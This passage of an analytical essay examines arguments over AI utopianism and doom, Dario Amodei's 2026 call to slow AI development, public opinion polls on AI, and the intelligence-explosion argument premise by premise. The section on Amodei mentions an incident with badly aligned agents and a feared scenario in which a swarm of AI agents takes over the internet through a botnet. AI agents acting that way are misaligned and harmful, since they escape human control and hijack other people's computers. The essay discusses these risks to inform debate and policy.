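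O'Sullivan's evidence that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is weaker than it looks. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared, so the main American rule linked to the alleged distraction was no longer in force. O'Sullivan also concedes that the European Union's AI Act regulates present harms and future risks together. To establish distraction, he would need a case in which a protection for workers failed because legislators were busy with extinction, and he doesn't offer one. Experiments have also found little sign that warnings about extinction reduce the public's concern about present harms.

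His argument about money and careers is stronger. Philanthropists connected with effective altruism have funded a great deal of safety research, and young researchers notice which topics get grants. Brennan replies that the movement's large funders support both present and future causes, which is true but doesn't help a researcher whose subject they ignore.

Dystopian warnings can draw attention away from present harms, but utopian promises may be worse because companies can use them to excuse those harms. O'Sullivan describes companies that answer complaints about their energy use by saying that AGI might one day solve climate change.

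### Who gains from the warnings

O'Sullivan calls executives who warn of catastrophe "entrepreneurs of the apocalypse". He argues that they make themselves look indispensable, then use the danger to justify enormous spending and their own control over it. His best evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and the board members who had opposed him were leaving. The episode is good evidence that a company's stated mission may not survive a conflict with its investors and employees, but it isn't evidence about whether the technology is dangerous.

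Someone's motive for making an argument can be a reason to check it, but never refutes it. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) make the same point in *The men building AI want us to fear it* by proposing a new camp for people who think both that the AI bosses may be fooling everyone and that AI may kill everyone.

Many of those who warn have nothing to gain from the companies' success. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, and Kokotajlo left OpenAI. Coxon, who left Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hinton told the BBC that this was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible one. Those who warn can have interests of their own, since alarm sells books and attracts donations, but an interest in selling a book about a ban is very different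 from an interest in selling AI. The policies that Lifland, Yudkowsky and Soares want would stop the companies from building their most valuable future products.

Industry insiders are harder to classify. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the American government to regulate the industry that pays their salaries.

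### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, whose company was preparing to sell shares to the public, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident had shown what badly aligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

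Amodei had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when studying the dangers of weak models was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". By 2026 the models were good enough to learn from, and he thought even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, which Anthropic promised to do at once.
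2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all responded favourably.

*阿莫迪的响指* (锦缎, 2026), a Chinese business commentary, offers the most thorough marketing interpretation. It notes that Anthropic's revenue growth was slowing before the listing, and reads the essay as a way to recast the company's slowdown as an act of courage. On this reading, the call offered investors discipline, gave rivals a reason to spend less on the arms race, and promised customers such as banks and hospitals a supplier with on-site inspectors. The commentary doesn't dismiss the danger, though. It suggests that when the leading companies ask for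 a slowdown, there is danger ahead, or they want to make their lead permanent, or both.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) doesn't trust Amodei's plan, though he believes Amodei is sincere. He points out that every proposal would benefit Anthropic and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale. He also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent, because people who sit beside Anthropic's engineers and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs there. Bank supervisors, the precedent Amodei cites, have power because the state requires banks to admit them. Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei asks governments in the September essay to require the same access at other companies.

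Profit alone doesn't show whether a company's caution is sincere or marketing. Amodei's declared strategy, the "race to the top", is to make caution profitable so that competitors copy it. If the strategy works, responsible behaviour will attract staff, customers and investors, as a successful advertising campaign would. Cases where safety and profit conflict are better evidence of whether the caution is sincere.

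Some evidence of that kind has since appeared. On 30 November, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (the first and longest phase of training) by at least six weeks. He considers this a substantial sacrifice when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It is hard to see what a purely commercial company would gain from such a delay.

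The company also made a much smaller concession, promising to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The rise suggests that investors didn't expect the restraint to be ruinous, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of anyone's motives.

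According to 锦缎, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because the timing was wrong while people were arguing about safety. By Karpf's own test, delaying the share sale, Altman looks more sincere than Amodei, yet Karpf trusts Altman far less. A single costly gesture can have several explanations, so a commitment is more convincing if its author can't withdraw it. Anthropic can still shorten its waiting period or send its evaluators home. A law would remove that freedom, and Amodei has asked for one that sets a minimum and lets states be stricter in most areas. A company that wanted only the appearance of regulation would have preferred a weak federal law that overrode the states.

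On balance, the evidence suggests that Anthropic's belief is sincere and also happens to suit the company. Anthropic's conduct when a competitor overtakes it could change this assessment. If it kept its evaluators and accepted a longer delay while losing customers, the marketing explanation would be very hard to maintain. If it dropped the evaluators, Karpf would have been right that the concern comes second to the business.

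### Whom the charge fits

The accusation that utopians and dystopians share assumptions and interests is strongest against executives and investors. Altman treats AI progress as inevitable, and his company needs investors to believe in the takeoff. Amodei does not ignore human institutions, but he treats the building of powerful AI as unstoppable, and his company profits if others agree. Andreessen, who invests in technology companies, writes as though progress had a will of its own.

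Hinton, Coxon, Lifland, Yudkowsky and Soares share much less with the executives. They also think very powerful AI may be close, but they don't think people must accept it, and they have no stake in selling it. The only serious accusation left against them is that they overestimate how fast and how far AI will improve, and studying their motives or intellectual ancestors can't settle whether they do.

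O'Sullivan argues that the public, not a few companies, should decide what kinds of AI people build, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. If it does arrive, the case for public control becomes stronger, so his position is closer to that of some of the people he criticises than he acknowledges in his essay.

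## What the media and the public say about AI's future

In 2026 polls, most Americans expected AI to bring both good and harm, so the public that O'Sullivan wants to put in charge of AI isn't simply split between utopians and dystopians. Far more people expected the harm to outweigh the good than the reverse.

### Stories in films and in the news

The belief that debate about AI has split in two is based more on impressions than on counts. Many of the experts Chubb and colleagues spoke to for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that films and books had polarised people's views of the technology. They may be right about the films, but pollsters find a great many people in the middle, where there would be few if opinion were polarised.

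The tone of news coverage is harder to judge. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a 2023 study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins for the observation that alarmist reporting often concerns human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This does not show what share of all articles is alarmist, hopeful or mixed, and headlines from 2023 are a poor guide to coverage in 2026.

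There is better evidence about how people imagine AI. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, ran the *AI narratives* project with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The project held four workshops on where common ideas about intelligent machines come from and how they affect research and public debate. According to the project, people typically think of AI as a superhuman intelligence with a body, an idea shaped by centuries of stories.

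"Typically" may be too strong. For *Scary Robots*, the 2019 British survey, Cave and colleagues asked people who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25% mentioned robots, while 42% gave a plausible definition involving computers that think, learn or decide. About 8% expressed anxiety instead of defining AI, often in a single word such as "creepy".

### What the British thought before ChatGPT

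Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 people and weighted the answers to match the UK population. Respondents rated each of the eight statements, drawn from the four pairs of hopes and fears, from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement.

Only two statements excited more people than they worried. AI making daily life easier excited 29% and worried 13%, and AI letting us live forever excited 25% and worried 21%. The idea of AI as a perfect friend, which the researchers had written as a hope, worried 30% and excited 11%. Two prospects worried the most people, at 51% each: machines replacing people in jobs and relationships, and people coming to prefer machines to one another. On each of the other six statements, the largest group gave a middling score or none.

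Cave and colleagues estimated that 10% to 20% of the population held utopian or dystopian views, because roughly that many had heard of each of the four most extreme statements or thought it likely to come true. But those figures are for each statement separately, so they may include people who expected AI both to end death and to ruin friendship, and whose views were therefore neither utopian nor dystopian.

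Nearly 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. "Who is going to ask me?" one wrote. Some blamed their age or lack of expertise, and others thought that companies and politicians never listened.

### Why dystopias are easier to describe

People may be gloomy about AI partly because they have few detailed hopes for it. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) propose that there is an "AI futures imagination gap", meaning that people can describe a terrible future with AI much more fully than a wonderful one. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest aged 19 to 23, none studying science or engineering. Half the interviews took place in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT appeared. Each student imagined a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately described what they really expected.

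More than half of the 60 participants said a bad future was easier to talk about than a good one. They could draw on plots from *Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*, and about a third named a film or series instead of describing a future. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting, although 45 didn't like the genre. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Descriptions of good futures tended to be short and domestic, with robots that cook and wash the dishes.

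Students who pictured a catastrophe did not necessarily expect one. Most thought the films exaggerated real problems, and they typically put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. They considered the modest conveniences much more achievable. Students in the later interviews relied less on films, because by then many had used AI themselves.

Vicsek and Pinter worry that people who can't picture a better society will find it hard to argue for one. Their interviews didn't test this, and they interviewed only a small group of students in one city, who can't represent the public. This difficulty may not be specific to AI. One student pointed out that a disaster offers more drama than a world where everyone is satisfied, which would also be true of a film about medicine or the climate. Interviews about another technology would show whether AI is a special case.

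### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

In 2024 Hoes and Gilardi tested whether stories about extinction distract people from present harms, in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they couldn't choose them afterwards to fit the results.

Participants were split into four groups. One read about AI's existential dangers, one about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits, each in five headlines with their opening lines. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the texts would differ only in topic. Participants then rated AI's dangers and benefits.

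People who read the existential headlines rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, in both the first and third experiments. They didn't rate its capability to cause immediate harm any lower, and in the first experiment they rated it 0.18 points higher.

The second experiment produced one contrary result. People who had read about existential danger rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance. People in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines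 they had read.

The experiments are good evidence that a frightening article doesn't make its readers forget about bias or job losses, but they can't show the effect of reading such articles for years. They also measured worry, and people can worry about several things at once. A regulator who assigns staff to extinction risk has fewer left to work on warehouse conditions. O'Sullivan's complaint was mostly about officials and funders, so these experiments don't refute it.

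### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and a quarter at about the right pace. AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly". People can give that answer without being dystopian, and Amodei, who is hopeful about AI, would presumably have given it too.

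Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Asked what AI companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. They were optimistic about AI's effect on science but worried about its effect on jobs.

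*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five, and strong feelings were mostly negative. In an Ipsos survey from October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, because polls that anyone can sign up for may be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, and 3% agreed.

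Americans' worry about AI has grown, but not steadily. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Quinnipiac found a more recent rise in the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, followed by 53% in September.

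The fear of extinction has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this concern in 2023. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

### Differences between countries

American opinion on AI doesn't represent the world's. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

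In a March survey by YouGov (2026), 62% of Americans who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected it to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults. This pattern does not support the conclusion that using AI makes people afraid of it. Something else may explain the pessimism in rich countries, such as how much people there think they have to lose. It is equally possible that Americans who already dislike AI avoid using it.

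### How the question changes the answer

Offering a middle option changes poll results a great deal. In June, 37% of Americans chose the middle option in Pew's question about concern and excitement. About three in ten chose it when Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) asked about AI's effects over the next 20 years, and when Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) asked about the next 10. Quinnipiac's question about daily life offers only harm and good, though people can decline to answer.

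| Poll (2026) | Subject of the question | Negative | Equal | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Pew Research Center, February | Impact on society over 20 years | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Impact on the United States over 10 years | 42% | 32% | 17% |
| YouGov, March | Effects on society | 47% | 27% | 16% |
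| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | More harm or more good in daily life | 53% | Not offered | 34% |

When the question has no middle option, the positive share is about double its level in the three questions on AI's impact, while the negative share is only moderately higher. This may mean that many people in the middle lean towards hope when they have to choose, but it is only weak evidence because the questions also differ in other ways.

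People are also more likely to expect AI to harm society than to harm them personally. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected AI's impact on society to be negative, but only 31% expected a negative impact on themselves. The gap was wider for work. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March release, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Views also varied by field. In education, 64% expected AI to do more harm than good and 27% expected the reverse, but Americans split almost evenly on health care, 45% to 43%.

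Wording affects poll results most when the question is about extinction. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, and 73% were concerned. Someone who puts the chance at 2% could honestly give that answer, since even a small chance of extinction is worth worrying about. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports another September poll, in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. Far fewer people think extinction is likely. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) puts the figure at 27% of 3,008 registered voters. Timing may explain some of the difference, because Jain's poll ended in early June, before the summer's incidents with AI agents and the warnings that followed in September.

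### How many people feel both hope and fear

YouGov's March survey comes closest to counting people with a one-sided view, because it separates "entirely" from "mostly". Fourteen per cent of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be entirely negative and 3% entirely positive. Another 33% expected mostly negative effects, 12% mostly positive and 27% an equal mixture. So about 72% expected both positive and negative effects, compared with about 17% who held a one-sided view. YouGov draws its respondents from a panel that people sign up for, the kind of sample Roser left out, but its totals are close to those of Pew and Annenberg.

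Quinnipiac's March poll also supports this, because it asked about excitement and concern separately. Thirty-five per cent of Americans were excited about AI and 80% were concerned. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% must have been both, and the figure could be as high as 35%. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 44% were excited and 50% were very concerned, compared with 12% and 31% among those who said they knew hardly anything. Both feelings were more common among people who said they knew more, whereas one would expect knowledge to push people towards one or the other if the public were dividing into camps.

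"Entirely negative" is still an imperfect measure of a dystopian view. A person might choose it because they expect lost jobs and higher electricity bills, but not ruin, while someone who expects AI to cure cancer and then kill everyone might choose "mostly negative". Judged by the outcome they expect, as many as 27% of voters in Jain's poll were dystopian, about twice YouGov's 14%.

But an account is fully dystopian only if it is built around the expectation of disaster, and most of those voters don't seem to base even their politics on it. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who did both. The rest of those who expected extinction may think the danger is a long way off, as the students in Budapest did, or that nobody will ask them, like the respondents in Britain. Some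 may have given a pollster a quick answer to a question they had never considered.

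## The intelligence-explosion argument, premise by premise

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good looked forward to this. He thought that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make.

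"Unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or the loop runs into a bottleneck. A machine might be able to design a better successor, but the successor could be only slightly better, or take ten years to build.

### Five premises

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) broke Good's argument into steps so that critics would have to say which one they reject. He distinguished three levels of machine: AI, at least as intelligent as an average person; AI+, more intelligent than any person; and AI++, as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that, barring "defeaters" such as a disaster or a decision to stop, there will be AI within centuries, AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and AI+ will lead to AI++ within further decades.

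The current debate is about AI research more than intelligence in general, so it helps to restate the argument in five premises:

1. AI can reach human skill at AI research.
2. AI with that skill can make better AI.
3. The gain repeats, because the better AI is also better at AI research.
4. Each round yields enough to keep the next one from slowing.
5. Nothing outside the loop stops it before superintelligence.

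Premises 1 and 2 correspond to Chalmers's first two steps. Premises 3 and 4 split his third step in two, because a loop can keep repeating and still achieve very little. Premise 5 covers his defeaters.

**Premise 1.** Chalmers gave two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. These reasons suggest human-level AI is possible, but they are little help in predicting when it will arrive. Chalmers thought it more likely than not by 2100 and would have been surprised to see it before 2040. Skill at AI research is a narrower requirement than human-level AI, and AI systems already do much of the engineering, though Anthropic reports that they remain well behind people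 at choosing which goals to pursue.

**Premise 2.** Chalmers argued that AI would come from an "extendible" method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning fits this description, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Sexual reproduction doesn't, because it produces human-level intelligence but people can't refine it to produce geniuses. Brain simulation doesn't either, because a more accurate simulation of an average brain would be no more intelligent. The premise could still fail if human intelligence were at the limit of what is possible, or of what human-level designers can build. Chalmers thought either would be a strange coincidence.

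**Premise 3.** For the gain to repeat, each new system must be better at AI research, not just at other tasks such as translating poetry. Chalmers described the ability this requires as "self-amplifying", meaning that any increase in it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems that have it. Programming is one candidate. This version of the argument doesn't require defining intelligence or measuring it on a single scale.

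**Premise 4** most needs defending. It rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, capability multiplies a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. The first three premises are true in both cases.

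Chalmers defended proportionality by pointing out that a fairly small gap in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing worked at the very beginning of his field, when the most important ideas were still undiscovered. The philosopher David Thorstad concentrates on this weakness in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards.

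**Premise 5.** Wars, shortages and laws could stop the loop from outside. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the AI systems themselves, might choose not to build a more intelligent successor. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government wouldn't prevent the research, because a foreign power might then build such systems first. In 2026, Amodei gave a similar reason for opposing a pause.

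Even if all five premises are true, they describe only a machine that becomes extraordinarily good at AI research. The conclusion that it would be superintelligent also requires that skill at AI research bring other skills with it. Chalmers saw this gap and thought the link could be indirect, because a system that excels at designing AI might be a poor diplomat but could perhaps design another system that is a good one. He called the strength of these links an open question.

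### Which objection applies to which premise

The main objections to an intelligence explosion are often listed together, but they apply to different premises and, if correct, imply different futures.

| Premise | Main objection | What happens if the objection is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI reaches human skill at AI research | AI may not acquire the judgment to choose and interpret experiments | People stay in the loop and limit its speed |
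| 2. Such AI can make better AI | A machine can't raise its intelligence by working on itself alone | The loop doesn't start without outside help |
| 3. The gain repeats | Intelligence isn't one quantity, so a better system may be no better at AI research | A few improvements, then a halt |
| 4. Each round keeps the next from slowing | Improvements get harder to find, and experiments take time and compute | Progress continues without running away |
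| 5. Nothing outside stops the loop | Chips, power, money and physical law set limits, and people may intervene | Growth levels off, at a height that depends on the limit |

If intelligence isn't one quantity, there is also less reason to expect skill at AI research to bring the other skills that superintelligence requires.

The table omits society's slow adoption of new technology because this mainly affects what happens after the explosion. A laboratory could build a superintelligence even if hospitals had not yet adopted the previous year's software. Slow adoption could still weaken premise 5 indirectly, because AI companies need customers or investors to pay for their chips.

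A sceptic can block the argument by refuting just one premise, but this wouldn't rule out superintelligence. If premise 4 is false, for example, people and AI systems could still build it together over several decades of ordinary research. Society would have longer to prepare, but it would still have to work out how to control such a machine.

### Six ideas that are easy to confuse

People use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean very different things. According to a METR note on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, some writers apply it to any feedback from AI's capabilities to AI's improvement, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI that improves itself with no human help. Anthropic uses the last meaning, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". Under the broadest meaning, RSI began years ago. In 2016, for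 instance, a neural network helped find better training algorithms. Because the term's meaning varies so much, Cunningham and colleagues avoid using it as a technical term.

Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes a distinction drawn by Jack Clark, a co-author of Anthropic's account. In Clark's "maximalist" version, an AI system designs its own successor, and in his "prosaic" version, AI makes the laboratories more and more productive. A claim that recursive self-improvement has arrived could mean either.

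*Full automation of AI research* means that AI can do the research without people. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI timelines, proposes three milestones, which Cunningham also quotes. At adequacy, machines can just about keep a field going without people, however slowly. At parity, removing the machines would slow the field more than removing all the people. At supremacy, removing the people would speed the field up. A laboratory could reach adequacy, and so technically automate its research, well before it was worth dismissing its staff. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, researchers who model AI progress, set a much higher standard, which is AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast.

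*Self-sustaining acceleration.* AI progress could speed up because companies buy more chips and hire more people. The acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue with the number of chips and people held fixed. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, this happens when a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the pace of further improvement by more than 1%. Fully automating research doesn't guarantee this, because automated researchers can also run out of good ideas. Acceleration could also be self-sustaining while a fixed number of people still do part of the work.

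A self-sustaining acceleration can also be temporary. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage 100 times as efficient would slightly less than double overall efficiency, because the other stage would still use as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect such spurts because AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of training than others.

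In his reply to 26 commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase to superintelligence, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. If AI became a thousand times more capable in a year and then stopped improving, Chalmers could call it an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues could not. A finding that there will be no explosion in their sense would therefore do little to reassure anyone worried about one in Chalmers's sense.

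A *finite-time singularity* is a curve in a mathematical model that reaches infinity at a definite date. "Singularity" on its own is much vaguer. Vinge meant a break in history, while the economist William Nordhaus defined it as economic growth above 20% a year. Thorstad gives a good example of why a curve isn't a forecast. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to the history of world population, and it reached infinity in 2026, though the actual population this year is a little over eight billion.

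Davidson defines *explosive economic growth* as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, which would double the economy in under three years. Such growth doesn't require superintelligence. The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek argue that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. Conversely, an intelligence explosion might leave the economy largely unchanged for a time. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce most of the economic value. If the narrow capabilities depend on tasks that a computer can check, they could accelerate while progress on messier work remained slow.

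### The growth equation

Many models of an intelligence explosion start from one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is the AI's capability and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how strongly capability feeds back into progress. When r is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth. When r is less than 1, it improves less than twice as fast, so percentage growth slows down. When r is greater than 1, it improves more than twice as fast, and the curve reaches infinity in a finite time.

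The exponent r expresses premise 4 as a number. Taking A as 1 at the start and k as 1 per year gives these values:

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 years | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 7.4 | Infinite |

The three curves look fairly similar for the first year, then separate because their doubling times differ. When r is 1, every doubling takes about eight months. When r is 0.5, each takes about 41% longer than the one before. When r is 1.5, each takes about 29% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

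Economists derive r from two effects. If the amount of compute is fixed, doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles the number of AI researchers that a laboratory can run. Twice as many researchers usually make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate each other's work, and economists measure this effect with an exponent, λ. Ideas also become harder to find as efficiency rises, at a rate β. Together these give r = 1 + λ − β, so growth keeps accelerating if λ is larger than β. Whether it is larger is an empirical question about how quickly improvements get harder to find.

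Small differences in r have little effect at first but a large one later. After 1.9 years, A is 5.7 if r is 0.9, 6.7 if r is 1, and 8.2 if r is 1.1. Nobody can measure AI capability well enough to be sure of telling those apart. After ten years, A is about 1,000 if r is 0.9 and about 22,000 if r is 1, and it has gone to infinity if r is 1.1.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In this equation, any growth faster than exponential must end in a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. He replaces A^r with an arbitrary function of A and asks what makes the curve reach infinity.

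His main counterexample is dA/dt = A × log A. The percentage growth rate equals log A, which keeps rising as A rises, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A rises so slowly that A is still finite at every date. If A starts at about 2.7 and time is in years, it reaches about 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and 500 million after three. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already named this pattern, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at any given time, a "Type I" growth explosion. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite by a certain date.

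The A × log A case could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of that number, because colleagues benefit slightly from each other's work. Ord admits that this requires a narrow range of functions, and that duplicated work or scarcer ideas could easily push growth outside that range. The example matters mainly once the model includes the time each round takes.

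### Generation time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if an AI system became slightly better every instant and used the gain immediately. Real improvement comes in steps, because somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time.

Feedback in a sound system also comes in steps. If a microphone is 30 metres from a loudspeaker, each rise in volume takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the steps can sound like one continuous rise. In AI development a round can take months, and the steps change the result. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to A squared. If the growth is continuous, A reaches infinity after one year. If it comes in yearly steps, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, more than three million. This is still much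 faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite, because a finite number of finite steps adds up to a finite number.

A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, which is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers takes over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the infinite series finishes within four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion, and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion because a faster machine may have the same thoughts as a slower one.

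A singularity requires the rounds of improvement to shorten fast enough that their total time is finite. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the first hundred rounds take about five years and the first million about 14. The total keeps growing without limit, so there is no singularity, however large the improvement in each round. If the rounds shorten a little faster, the total time is finite, and even tiny gains can add up to infinity, provided the gains don't shrink too quickly.

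Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI agent can already rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But a scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research, so Ord expects improvements from this loop to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Improving the main training run takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. AI may greatly shorten these loops, but each probably has some minimum duration.

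The result weakens the case for an intelligence explosion as Cunningham and colleagues define it, but it weakens the case for Chalmers's version much less. If each round of improvement makes AI 10% more capable, and AI cuts the length of a round from a year to a week but can't shorten it any further, capability goes from growing 10% a year to multiplying about 140-fold a year. This is ordinary exponential growth with no singularity, but it could take AI from human level to far beyond it in less time than a parliament takes to debate a bill.

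Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times. He also warns against inferring a singularity from a short run of data. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the growth rate kept rising in equal steps, there would never be a singularity, although many people would see a curve heading for infinity.

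A measurement can reach infinity while AI remains limited. For example, a system that never failed at the kind of task METR tests would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be poor at learning something new. A rising curve counts as evidence of an intelligence explosion only once someone has shown that the quantity it plots would matter if it became very large.

### A plateau can be very high

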